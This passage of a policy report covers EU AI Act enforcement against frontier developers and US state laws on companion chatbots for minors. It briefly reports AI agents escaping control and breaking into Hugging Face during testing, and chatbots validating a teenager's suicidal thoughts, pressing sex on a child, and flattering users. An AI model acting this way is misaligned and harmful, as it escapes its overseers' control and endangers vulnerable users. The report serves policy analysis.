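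Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and sets in advance the levels of risk it will accept. It then tests the model against those levels and normally sends the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the EU market. The chapter also sets deadlines for incident reports: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach and ten for a death. The five-day deadline covers the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt, which makes the code stricter than California's SB 53 on this point.

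Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the duties behind it whether or not they sign. The code had 27 signatories by mid-September 2025, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Elon Musk's X signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, as the legal guide *Article 55* explains. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and other developers more requests for information, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

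### From a first question to a recall

If the AI Office suspects that a developer has overlooked a dangerous hacking ability in its new model, it can start with a "structured dialogue" to discuss the concern with the company before making any formal demand. The Commission can then request documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

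If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can appoint outside experts and ask for technical access to the model, including its source code.

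If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 93* page describes a way to settle earlier, in which the developer offers commitments and the Commission makes them binding and closes the matter.

The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, including by refusing to provide information, give access or carry out an ordered measure. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

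Anthropic had no such protections in June, when the US Commerce Department sent it an order without giving reasons. The European procedure is fairer and much slower. A developer can release a model without waiting for the Office's approval, so the procedure is not a licensing system.

### The first four months of enforcement

For the first year after the duties took effect, the Office could only ask for cooperation, and it got some. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the public knew, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

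The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set dealt with security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

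In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to the German-language report *KI-Angriffe*. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

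Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that by December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies, either that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and said that it had "only sent requests for information", so it had not yet used its stronger powers.

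California had already sued OpenAI by then. The Commission is moving at its usual pace. Christoph recalls that it opened proceedings against X within months of gaining powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but fined nobody in the first year. AI developers move faster, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released new models while the Commission was exchanging letters with them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same political family as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

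The Hugging Face attack is also a legally awkward first case because it came from a test done before a model's release, and the Act generally exempts such testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55, reproduced in *EU AI Act*, gives this argument some support because it requires developers to assess risks that come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules also apply to some models that a company uses internally, if they are essential to a service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU.

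A court may have to settle the question. If the exemption applies, the Office would have no authority over the tests that caused the harm, even though it could demand all information about the models OpenAI sells in Europe. If the exemption does not apply, the Office could investigate such tests without the limits that OpenAI set for METR.

### Staff, pay and money

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, but only about half worked in the two units that supervise developers. According to Soares, the regulation and compliance unit had 34 people and the AI safety unit had 38, though other counts of the safety unit range from 37 to just over 40. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. AISI, which has no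 law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

The request about training data alone went to more than 30 companies, not counting developers that had already published their summaries. The two units have fewer than two and a half people for each company that received it. But most of the danger comes from a few companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its staff on the developers of the most capable models.

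The Office has attracted some well-qualified people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit hired researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI. But its job advertisements in 2025 offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn more than a million. Pay scales are rigid, and hiring takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must also be EU citizens, and the Office is under pressure to balance nationalities. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality and pays more than the usual civil service rates. At least two of the Office's staff left for AISI in 2025.

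The top posts took longest to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from the Office's creation in June 2024 until Matthieu Delescluse's appointment in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that he is a career official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct experience of AI safety. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as enforcement was about to begin in 2026. A scientific panel of 60 outside experts also supports the Office.

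Figures from the Center for Future Generations, cited by Transformer, put the Office's funding at €46.5 million and AISI's initial funding at £100 million. The two sums may cover different periods, but the Office began with less money than AISI, which has no legal powers.

The two units may gain 38 more staff, which would bring them to about 110 people, but Soares reports that the new posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described the additional staff as if they were about to start work. Voss has called for at least 200 people in the same units, and the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

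The Office is still building the means to use its right of access. In September the Commission was working on its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If AISI's director was right that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 that month, the Office had no more access to the model than AISI did, despite its legal powers.

### National authorities and the omnibus

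Much of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that filters job applicants, and it leaves most enforcement of those rules to national authorities. Their preparations have been uneven. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) examined how the 27 member states were preparing to run "sandboxes", schemes in which a company tests a new system under a regulator's supervision. The Act originally gave every country until August 2026 to set one up.

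Ahern found considerable problems with capacity, and a risk that national bodies would interpret the Act differently and companies would choose the most convenient body. About 30% of member states had no comparable scheme for financial technology in 2024, possibly because they lacked expertise, staff or money. Her evidence is from June 2025 and covers preparation, so it cannot show how well these authorities enforce the law. Europe's privacy law is a discouraging precedent. Christoph notes that critics have accused some national privacy regulators of inconsistent enforcement, and that some had too few resources. The Commission avoids this problem with frontier models by supervising them itself.

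In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. Negotiators agreed on the text on 7 May 2026, the European Parliament (2026) adopted it on 16 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the rules it postponed would have applied. The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* emphasises that the omnibus cancelled nothing already in force.

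| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

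The lack of technical standards was a real reason for the delay. The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, secure and open to human oversight, but it relies on European standards to define what that means for a given product. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply. Without a standard, each company has to work out for itself how accurate its system must be, and a regulator may later disagree. Developers of frontier models had less of this problem, because the Act lets them rely on the code of practice until standards exist.

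According to *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026), the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, personally lobbied to take regulated products out of the Act entirely and won support from France and Italy. The dispute almost sank the deal a week before negotiators reached it. Merz was concerned about industrial products, and the governments left the frontier rules alone.

The omnibus gave the AI Office the added job of supervising AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and systems built into very large platforms. This spares the biggest companies from dealing with 27 national authorities, but it gives the same small staff more to do.

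### What a fine would cost

The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum sets the maximum only for developers with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times New York's $1 million maximum for a first violation.

| Maximum penalty for a developer with $50 billion in revenue | Amount | Share of revenue | Time to earn it |
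|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
| Illinois, each violation | $3 million | 0.006% | About half an hour |

A state could multiply its penalty by proving several violations, but New York would need to prove about 500, at up to $3 million each after the first, to reach the European maximum. The Commission must keep a fine proportionate and take account of any commitments the developer has made, so a first fine would probably be far below that maximum, though even a tenth of it would be $150 million. Losing the European market could cost a large developer more than any fine.

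### Models built outside Europe

Critics of the AI Act say it slows European companies while the models that matter come from elsewhere. McNeil describes the EU as a distant third in AI, behind the United States and China. According to a New York Times investigation that Uuk summarises, worries about competitiveness slowed the Act's implementation, and the commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strictly if other countries would not do the same.

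The objection is strongest against the rules on high-risk uses, which directly affect European manufacturers and employers and which the omnibus postponed. It is weaker against the frontier rules, because most of the heavier duties fall on Europe's competitors. The safety unit supervises companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China's DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though France's Mistral AI has signed the code too.

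Defenders of the Act reply that it applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model, and that few developers would give up such a large market. The American companies' behaviour partly supports this. Most of the largest signed the code, and Transformer reports that some frontier developers were interested in using it as a baseline worldwide. But the same companies also cooperate with AISI, which cannot bar them from a market, so fear of losing the EU market cannot be their only reason for cooperating.

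The EU also cannot use market access to influence a company that does not need the European market. If a developer kept its most capable model out of Europe, European businesses would lose a useful tool, but an agent running in a California laboratory could still break into a European hospital's computer systems.

Using the leverage would also be politically difficult. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under another law, and Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also wants to promote European AI and has to deal with Washington. Its technical staff may find that a model is too dangerous to sell, but an order to withdraw it would need political leaders prepared for a trade dispute.

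In November several research and advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. Uuk, summarizing their letter, also points to a more basic weakness, which is that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, including how much computing power they used. Until the Office can check these figures, it relies largely on developers to tell it which models have crossed the 10²⁵ threshold.

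## Chatbot laws for minors and why they pass more easily than controls on frontier models

Frontier laws mostly deal with disasters that have not happened yet, but families already blame companion chatbots for several deaths, including those of children. A companion chatbot sustains a human-like relationship with its user. Character.AI and Replika offer this openly, with characters that users can choose or design. General assistants such as ChatGPT often fall under the legal definitions too, because they remember earlier conversations and reply in a warm, personal tone.

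### The deaths and lawsuits behind the laws

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued. In May 2025 the judge rejected the company's free-speech defence and let the case continue as a product liability claim. Google and Character.AI settled the case in January 2026, along with other families' suits, according to The Indian Express, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

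The case that most influenced legislators was that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California legislators, lists similar allegations about a 13-year-old in Colorado and a 17-year-old in Georgia. It also lists cases of violence against other people, including one in which an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier over posts about gun violence but had not told the Canadian police.

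Companies changed their products before any of the new laws required it. OpenAI announced parental controls within weeks of the Raine family's lawsuit, and Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in late 2025. That December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies to demand further changes. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that their letter cited at least six deaths.

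Florida then became the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026, over ChatGPT's alleged role in a shooting at Florida State University and other harms. On 14 October eight more states filed separate suits in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance. OpenAI denies that its products are connected to the Florida shooting, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. In response to the eight suits, a spokesman quoted in Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) conceded that no system is perfect and pointed to the company's protections for younger users.

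### What the laws require

New York passed the first American law on companion chatbots in 2025, as part of its budget. Since that November, operators have had to remind all users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Operators must also look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users with such signs to a crisis service (WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025)).

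California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was the first to add protections specifically for minors. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. An earlier draft required independent audits (California Legislature, *SB 243*), but legislators removed that requirement. James Steyer, who heads the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the result "basically a Nothing Burger".

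Washington's HB 2225, signed in March 2026, goes further by requiring operators to remind minors every hour that they are talking to AI. Operators must also prevent "manipulative engagement techniques", such as a chatbot acting hurt when a child tries to end a conversation. A law firm's comparison on Mondaq (2026) rated the law the strongest of the four state laws it examined, though stricter ones soon followed.

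Connecticut's SB 5 bars companies from offering minors a chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot could have a romantic, erotic or sexually explicit exchange with them. It also bans seven other kinds of behaviour, including putting validation ahead of factual accuracy. The law covers almost any AI model that simulates human conversation. According to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper thinks this could in practice stop companies from offering the state's under-18s any general-purpose chatbot, because no developer can reliably prevent every forbidden answer.

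In September 2026 California replaced SB 243's rules for users known to be minors with a much longer law, SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) sets out its main duties. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children and document how it reduces them. By default, a child can use the chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and receives no push notifications. If a child dies or is seriously injured and the operator knows that its chatbot played a part, the operator must keep the conversations for at least three years.

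New York's second law, which Governor Hochul signed on 28 October, lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not offer to minors. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars chatbots from suggesting that they are alive or have emotions, implying a personal relationship with the user, giving "personal opinions" or flattering the user. Chatbots also may not encourage a child to keep secrets or avoid professional help. The attorney general can add to the list by regulation.

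| | California, SB 243 (2025) | Washington, HB 2225 | Connecticut, SB 5 | California, Adam's Law | New York, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Mostly July 2027 | January 2027 |
| Age checks | No | No | Optional, but they protect the operator | Yes, unless all users get the child protections | Yes, before offering a banned feature |
| Outside audits | No | No | No | Every two years, from 2029 | No |
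| Who can sue | Injured users | Injured users | Attorney general and parents | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm | Attorney general |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Actual damages, which a court can increase up to a $25,000 cap | Civil penalties, actual and punitive damages | Up to $15,000 per child, plus damages | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages |

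### Rules on content and rules on design

Some of these rules, including the bans on sexual material for minors and on encouraging suicide, govern the content of what a chatbot says. These bans resemble the standards that already apply to adults who talk to children.

Other rules concern design choices that affect how a product keeps a user's attention and builds an attachment, such as time limits, push notifications, memory and training a model to agree with its users. A study by Stanford computer scientists, cited by the Assembly committee, found that AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Participants also came to trust the flattering models more and wanted to use them again. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep a feature that can harm their users, and banning particular subjects would not remove it.

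Within a year, the laws have shifted from regulating chatbots' content towards regulating their design. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, described New York's second law as such a shift in an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. The shift matters for enforcement because an official can check a time limit by opening an account and waiting an hour, but needs many conversations and a standard of comparison to show that a model flatters children too much.

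Design rules can also conflict with one another. New York forbids chatbots from using what a minor said about their mental health in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. The rule is meant to stop chatbots from exploiting intimate knowledge, but read literally, it would also stop them from taking into account that a child had mentioned suicide the previous day. Adam Raine's conversations lasted for months, so a safeguard that judges each day separately could miss the pattern. California switches off long-term memory by default but lets parents turn it on.

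### Whether chatbot rules came first

People often assume that governments regulate chatbots first and frontier models later. The dates give only partial support for this.

| Date | Chatbots and minors | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | – | Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047 |
| September 2025 | – | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| October 2025 | Newsom signs SB 243 and vetoes a stricter bill, AB 1064 | – |
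| November 2025 | New York's first companion law takes effect | – |
| December 2025 | – | Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act |
| March 2026 | Washington enacts HB 2225 | Hochul signs the rewritten RAISE Act |
| May 2026 | Connecticut's legislature passes SB 5 | Illinois's legislature passes SB 315 |
| September 2026 | Newsom signs Adam's Law | – |
| October 2026 | Hochul signs New York's second companion law | – |

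California's frontier law, SB 53, came two weeks before its chatbot law, SB 243. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced SB 243 on 13 October and listed SB 53 as a bill he had already signed. In New York, the chatbot law came first. The European Union has banned AI that exploits children's vulnerabilities since February 2025, but its duties for general-purpose models applied a year before its general rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI.

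China fits the claim better. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, before any comparable Western law. They require services offered to the public to keep their output in line with "core socialist values" and to prevent minors from becoming dependent on them. They do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, proposed separate rules for human-like chatbots. The draft would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a human to take over when a user talks of suicide, and a guardian's consent before a minor could use a chatbot for emotional companionship. The 2023 rules were more about political control than child safety. But China also began with content because it already had a large agency for policing online content, and American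 states likewise started from powers they already had.

Chatbot bills clearly outnumber bills on frontier models. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) reports that legislators in 49 states and the District of Columbia had introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care since 2025, and that more than half of those states had enacted at least one. The total overstates activity on chatbots because it includes health care bills. IBTimes UK counted seven states with laws directly on companion chatbots by May 2026: California, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, New York, Oregon and Washington. Only California, New York and Illinois have passed comprehensive laws on frontier models.

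Chatbot laws for minors pass more easily than frontier controls in the states, but Congress has yet to pass either. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to verify users' ages. Chatbots would also have to disclose that they are AI at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. Companies whose chatbots encouraged suicide or sexual conduct by minors could face fines of up to $100,000 per offence, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026, but by June it had no date for a vote in the full Senate. Rival bills would require parental controls or stop companies from training models on children's data.

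### Two vetoes by the same governor

California's SB 1047, a strict frontier bill, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to be able to shut such a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year and keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing a disaster. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it targeted models by size and cost rather than by the risks of their actual use, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

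A year later Newsom also vetoed a strict chatbot bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. He called such interactions abhorrent but feared that such broad restrictions might shut minors out of these chatbots altogether, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

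Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed SB 53, and he vetoed AB 1064 but signed SB 243. In both cases, he rejected a bill that could have kept a product off the market and signed a milder one that required disclosure and safety procedures. At least in California in those two years, a bill's strictness explains the outcome better than its subject does.

In 2026, a bill's subject began to matter more to whether it passed. Adam's Law covers much of the chatbot behaviour that AB 1064 tried to forbid, but it requires "reasonable measures" to prevent that behaviour instead of banning every chatbot capable of it. That change gave Newsom a strict law he could sign. Connecticut and New York went further and passed outright prohibitions. No state has revived SB 1047's idea of keeping a dangerous frontier model off the market.

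### Victims and conversations that anyone can read

Legislators act more readily on the death of an identifiable person than on an estimate of catastrophic risk. Maria Raine brought a picture of her son Adam to the signing of Adam's Law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). She and her husband had also met legislators in several states. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, told Tulfo and Liu that Adam's death made the issue feel especially close to home. The harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent were hypothetical, so its supporters had no actual victims to cite.

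Having victims does not guarantee that a bill becomes law, however. Parents whose children died after harm on social media had campaigned in Washington for years when the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House let the bill lapse. Frontier AI also had a named victim in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the theft of a company's code moves voters less than the death of a child.

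The evidence in chatbot cases is also unusually easy to obtain and understand. A parent can find the conversations on a child's phone, and a legislator needs no training to see what is wrong with them. The attorneys general based their letter on parents' reports of such conversations. In one, a chatbot posing as a 21-year-old tried to persuade a 12-year-old girl that she was ready for sex. In another, a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide it. By contrast, OpenAI decided which records of the Hugging Face attack outside investigators could see.

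A transcript of what a chatbot wrote cannot prove that the user would have lived without it. Lawyers choose the worst passages for a complaint, and many of the young people in these cases were already in distress. Psychiatrists have treated dozens of patients with delusions after long conversations with chatbots, but the experts cited in the Assembly committee's analysis do not claim that chatbots cause psychosis. Legislators did not need to settle the question of causation, because a rule against encouraging a child's suicide is justified even if it would have prevented only some of the deaths.

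### Enforcement without a laboratory

State attorneys general could act on chatbots at once because every state already had a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertises a chatbot as safe for children and it is not, the state can sue under that law without proving anything about how the model works. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) notes that the eight states did not wait for federal AI rules. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said the states would not "hold our breath" for Congress.

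The newer chatbot laws build on this foundation. A violation of Washington's HB 2225 counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's existing consumer law. New York's law is part of its General Business Law. According to a New York State Senate press release, the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media helped write it.

Older laws can also be used against frontier risks, as in California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, brought under the state's Unfair Competition Law. But consumer law fits better when a chatbot harms its own user, because the victims of an escaped agent may never have bought anything from the developer or read its promises.

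Chatbot laws for minors also take much less expertise to enforce than controls on frontier models. An investigator can create an account as a 13-year-old and read the chatbot's replies, whereas testing whether a model can help to make a biological weapon takes specialists, secure facilities and months of preparation. Enforcement therefore costs less. California's Department of Justice estimated that AB 1064 would cost it about $500,000 or less, which is under 1% of AISI's annual budget. The department still could not have absorbed that cost without new funding, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

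This advantage shrinks as the laws become more ambitious. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) estimated that an early version of Adam's Law would bring significant one-off costs and major yearly costs for the attorney general, and more work for the courts. New York will have to decide when a model is optimising for engagement at the expense of its safeguards. Nobody can determine that from a handful of conversations, and the company has the data that would help.

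### Support across parties and costs to companies

Both parties support protecting children from chatbots. California's SB 243 passed the Senate by 33 votes to 3 and the Assembly by 59 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). Adam's Law first passed the California Senate by 39 to 0, and Connecticut's SB 5 passed that state's Senate by 32 to 4 and its House by 131 to 17.

Illinois's frontier law passed its House by 110 to 0, so chatbot laws are not alone in winning large majorities. The clearer difference is which states have acted. The three states with comprehensive frontier laws all have Democratic governors and legislatures. Idaho and Iowa, which Republicans run, have chatbot laws, and most of the nine states suing OpenAI over ChatGPT have Republican attorneys general. Concern about child safety has led conservative states to act on chatbots, though they have shown little interest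 in regulating frontier models.

Connecticut's SB 5 suggests that protections for minors can also help wider AI rules pass. In each of the two previous sessions, Senator James Maroney's AI bills passed the Senate but then failed because Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. In 2026 he and Lamont reached a deal. The 67-page law combines the chatbot rules with other proposals, some of which Lamont had requested. One House Republican who supported the bill said they could not oppose something so important for young people. The deal with the governor was probably decisive, but the chatbot provisions made the bill harder to vote against.

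The Trump administration has also exempted child safety from its campaign against state AI laws. The December 2025 order told officials drafting a national law to leave child protection out of it, and the White House's March framework endorsed protections for minors. This exemption gives states some confidence that their chatbot laws will last, but it doesn't explain why the first ones passed, because New York and California enacted theirs before the order. The exemption looks more like a result of the issue's popularity than a cause of it.

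Chatbot laws for minors burden frontier developers relatively little because they do not delay a new model for adults or limit what it can do at work. OpenAI already offered parental controls and alerts when it publicly supported Adam's Law. Requiring every company to offer them costs OpenAI less than it costs a small competitor starting from nothing. American Innovators Network, a start-up group, objected to the bill on those grounds.

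OpenAI had also tried to shape the rules itself. In January 2026 it joined Common Sense Media in proposing a California ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), which already included parental alerts and independent audits. Other child-safety groups objected to a company writing its own regulation, and one, Children Now, found many loopholes in the text. The sponsors put the measure on hold, and the legislature used much of its framework. This brought back, with OpenAI's support, the audits that legislators had dropped from SB 243 in 2025.

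The rest of the industry resisted more. Technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months of 2025 lobbying against that year's proposals, according to a campaign group cited in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, a business coalition's letter from April 2026, opposed Adam's Law unless legislators amended it, but also called the bill an important step in the right direction.

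Under Adam's Law, the penalty for an intentional violation that affected 67 children could exceed the $1 million maximum for a violation of SB 53. The possible total is far higher for a developer with millions of young users. The chatbot laws are easier on developers mainly because they don't interfere with research or release schedules.

### Free speech and vague terms

*NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026) reports that business groups attacked New York's new law as unconstitutionally vague and too broad as soon as Hochul signed it. The complaint about vagueness has some merit, because the law bans flattery, personal opinions and any suggestion of human emotion without defining them. If a girl tells a chatbot that she passed her maths exam and it replies that it is happy for her, that reply probably breaks the law. If it tells her she did very well,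 that may be flattery or just accurate feedback. Gluck doubts that anyone can tell where ordinary responsiveness ends and forbidden behaviour begins.

The law also covers features that produce a banned output "at any point", and no developer can guarantee that a language model will never produce a given kind of sentence. Suppose a chatbot sends New York's minors a million replies a day and one in 100,000 breaks the rules. If a court counted each of those ten replies as a violation, the company could owe up to $250,000 a day. Judges may well read the law more sensibly, but a cautious company could still shut minors out. The Business Council of New York State argues in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that losing access would hurt poorer students most, because some use AI in place of a private tutor.

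Supporters can reply that the law lets the attorney general clarify its terms by regulation and exempts some tools that cannot operate outside a narrow purpose. Better drafting would solve more of the problem. California forbids only "excessive" praise that is out of proportion to the context, and requires reasonable measures rather than perfect results. Washington explicitly exempts educational tools.

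A separate objection to age checks is that a company cannot identify children without checking adults too. The Business Council sees a contradiction in New York's law, which defines a protected minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18 but makes the operator verify everyone's age before offering a feature banned for minors. New York limits the intrusion by requiring companies to delete the information immediately in most cases and to offer at least one method that needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous. Adults still face an extra step before they can use a lawful product.

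The free-speech question is harder, and American courts have barely begun to answer it. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, covers the way social media companies select posts by algorithm. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that the protection may weaken when an AI system makes the choices, because no person has decided what to express. The Assembly committee's staff rely on this idea and on the law professor Cass Sunstein, who thinks the government can stop an AI that operates on its own. The Florida judge in the Setzer case also rejected the free-speech defence, but the case was settled, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

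Sunstein adds that restrictions on AI may violate the rights of human beings, including those who want to read its output. Minors have such rights too, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling them violent video games. In 2025, however, it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. Given these rulings, the bans on sexual material are probably the parts of the chatbot laws least vulnerable to legal challenge. A ban on expressing opinions is the most vulnerable, because it covers every opinion, however harmless. Limits on notifications and memory fall in between. They are easier to defend than a ban on opinions because they regulate how a product works more than the content it produces.

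Frontier laws are less open to this kind of challenge because they do not restrict what a model may tell its users. Their main weakness under the First Amendment is that they compel companies to publish information. Courts could still strike down parts of the chatbot laws, despite the popularity that helped them pass.

### Auditors, attention and money

Chatbot laws could help governments build the capacity to oversee frontier models, and California's audit requirement is the best example. Under Adam's Law, operators must have an independent audit by January 2029 or before they first release a chatbot, whichever is later. They need another every two years and before any major change that increases the risk to children. The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026).

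The legislature weakened the audit requirement before passing it. In June the bill still called for yearly audits and required operators to send the full reports to the attorney general. The final law requires only a summary, though the attorney general can demand the full report for cause. Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need an audit but do not have to submit or publish a summary of it. The public may therefore learn least about companion apps from small operators, which have fewer staff to work on safety.

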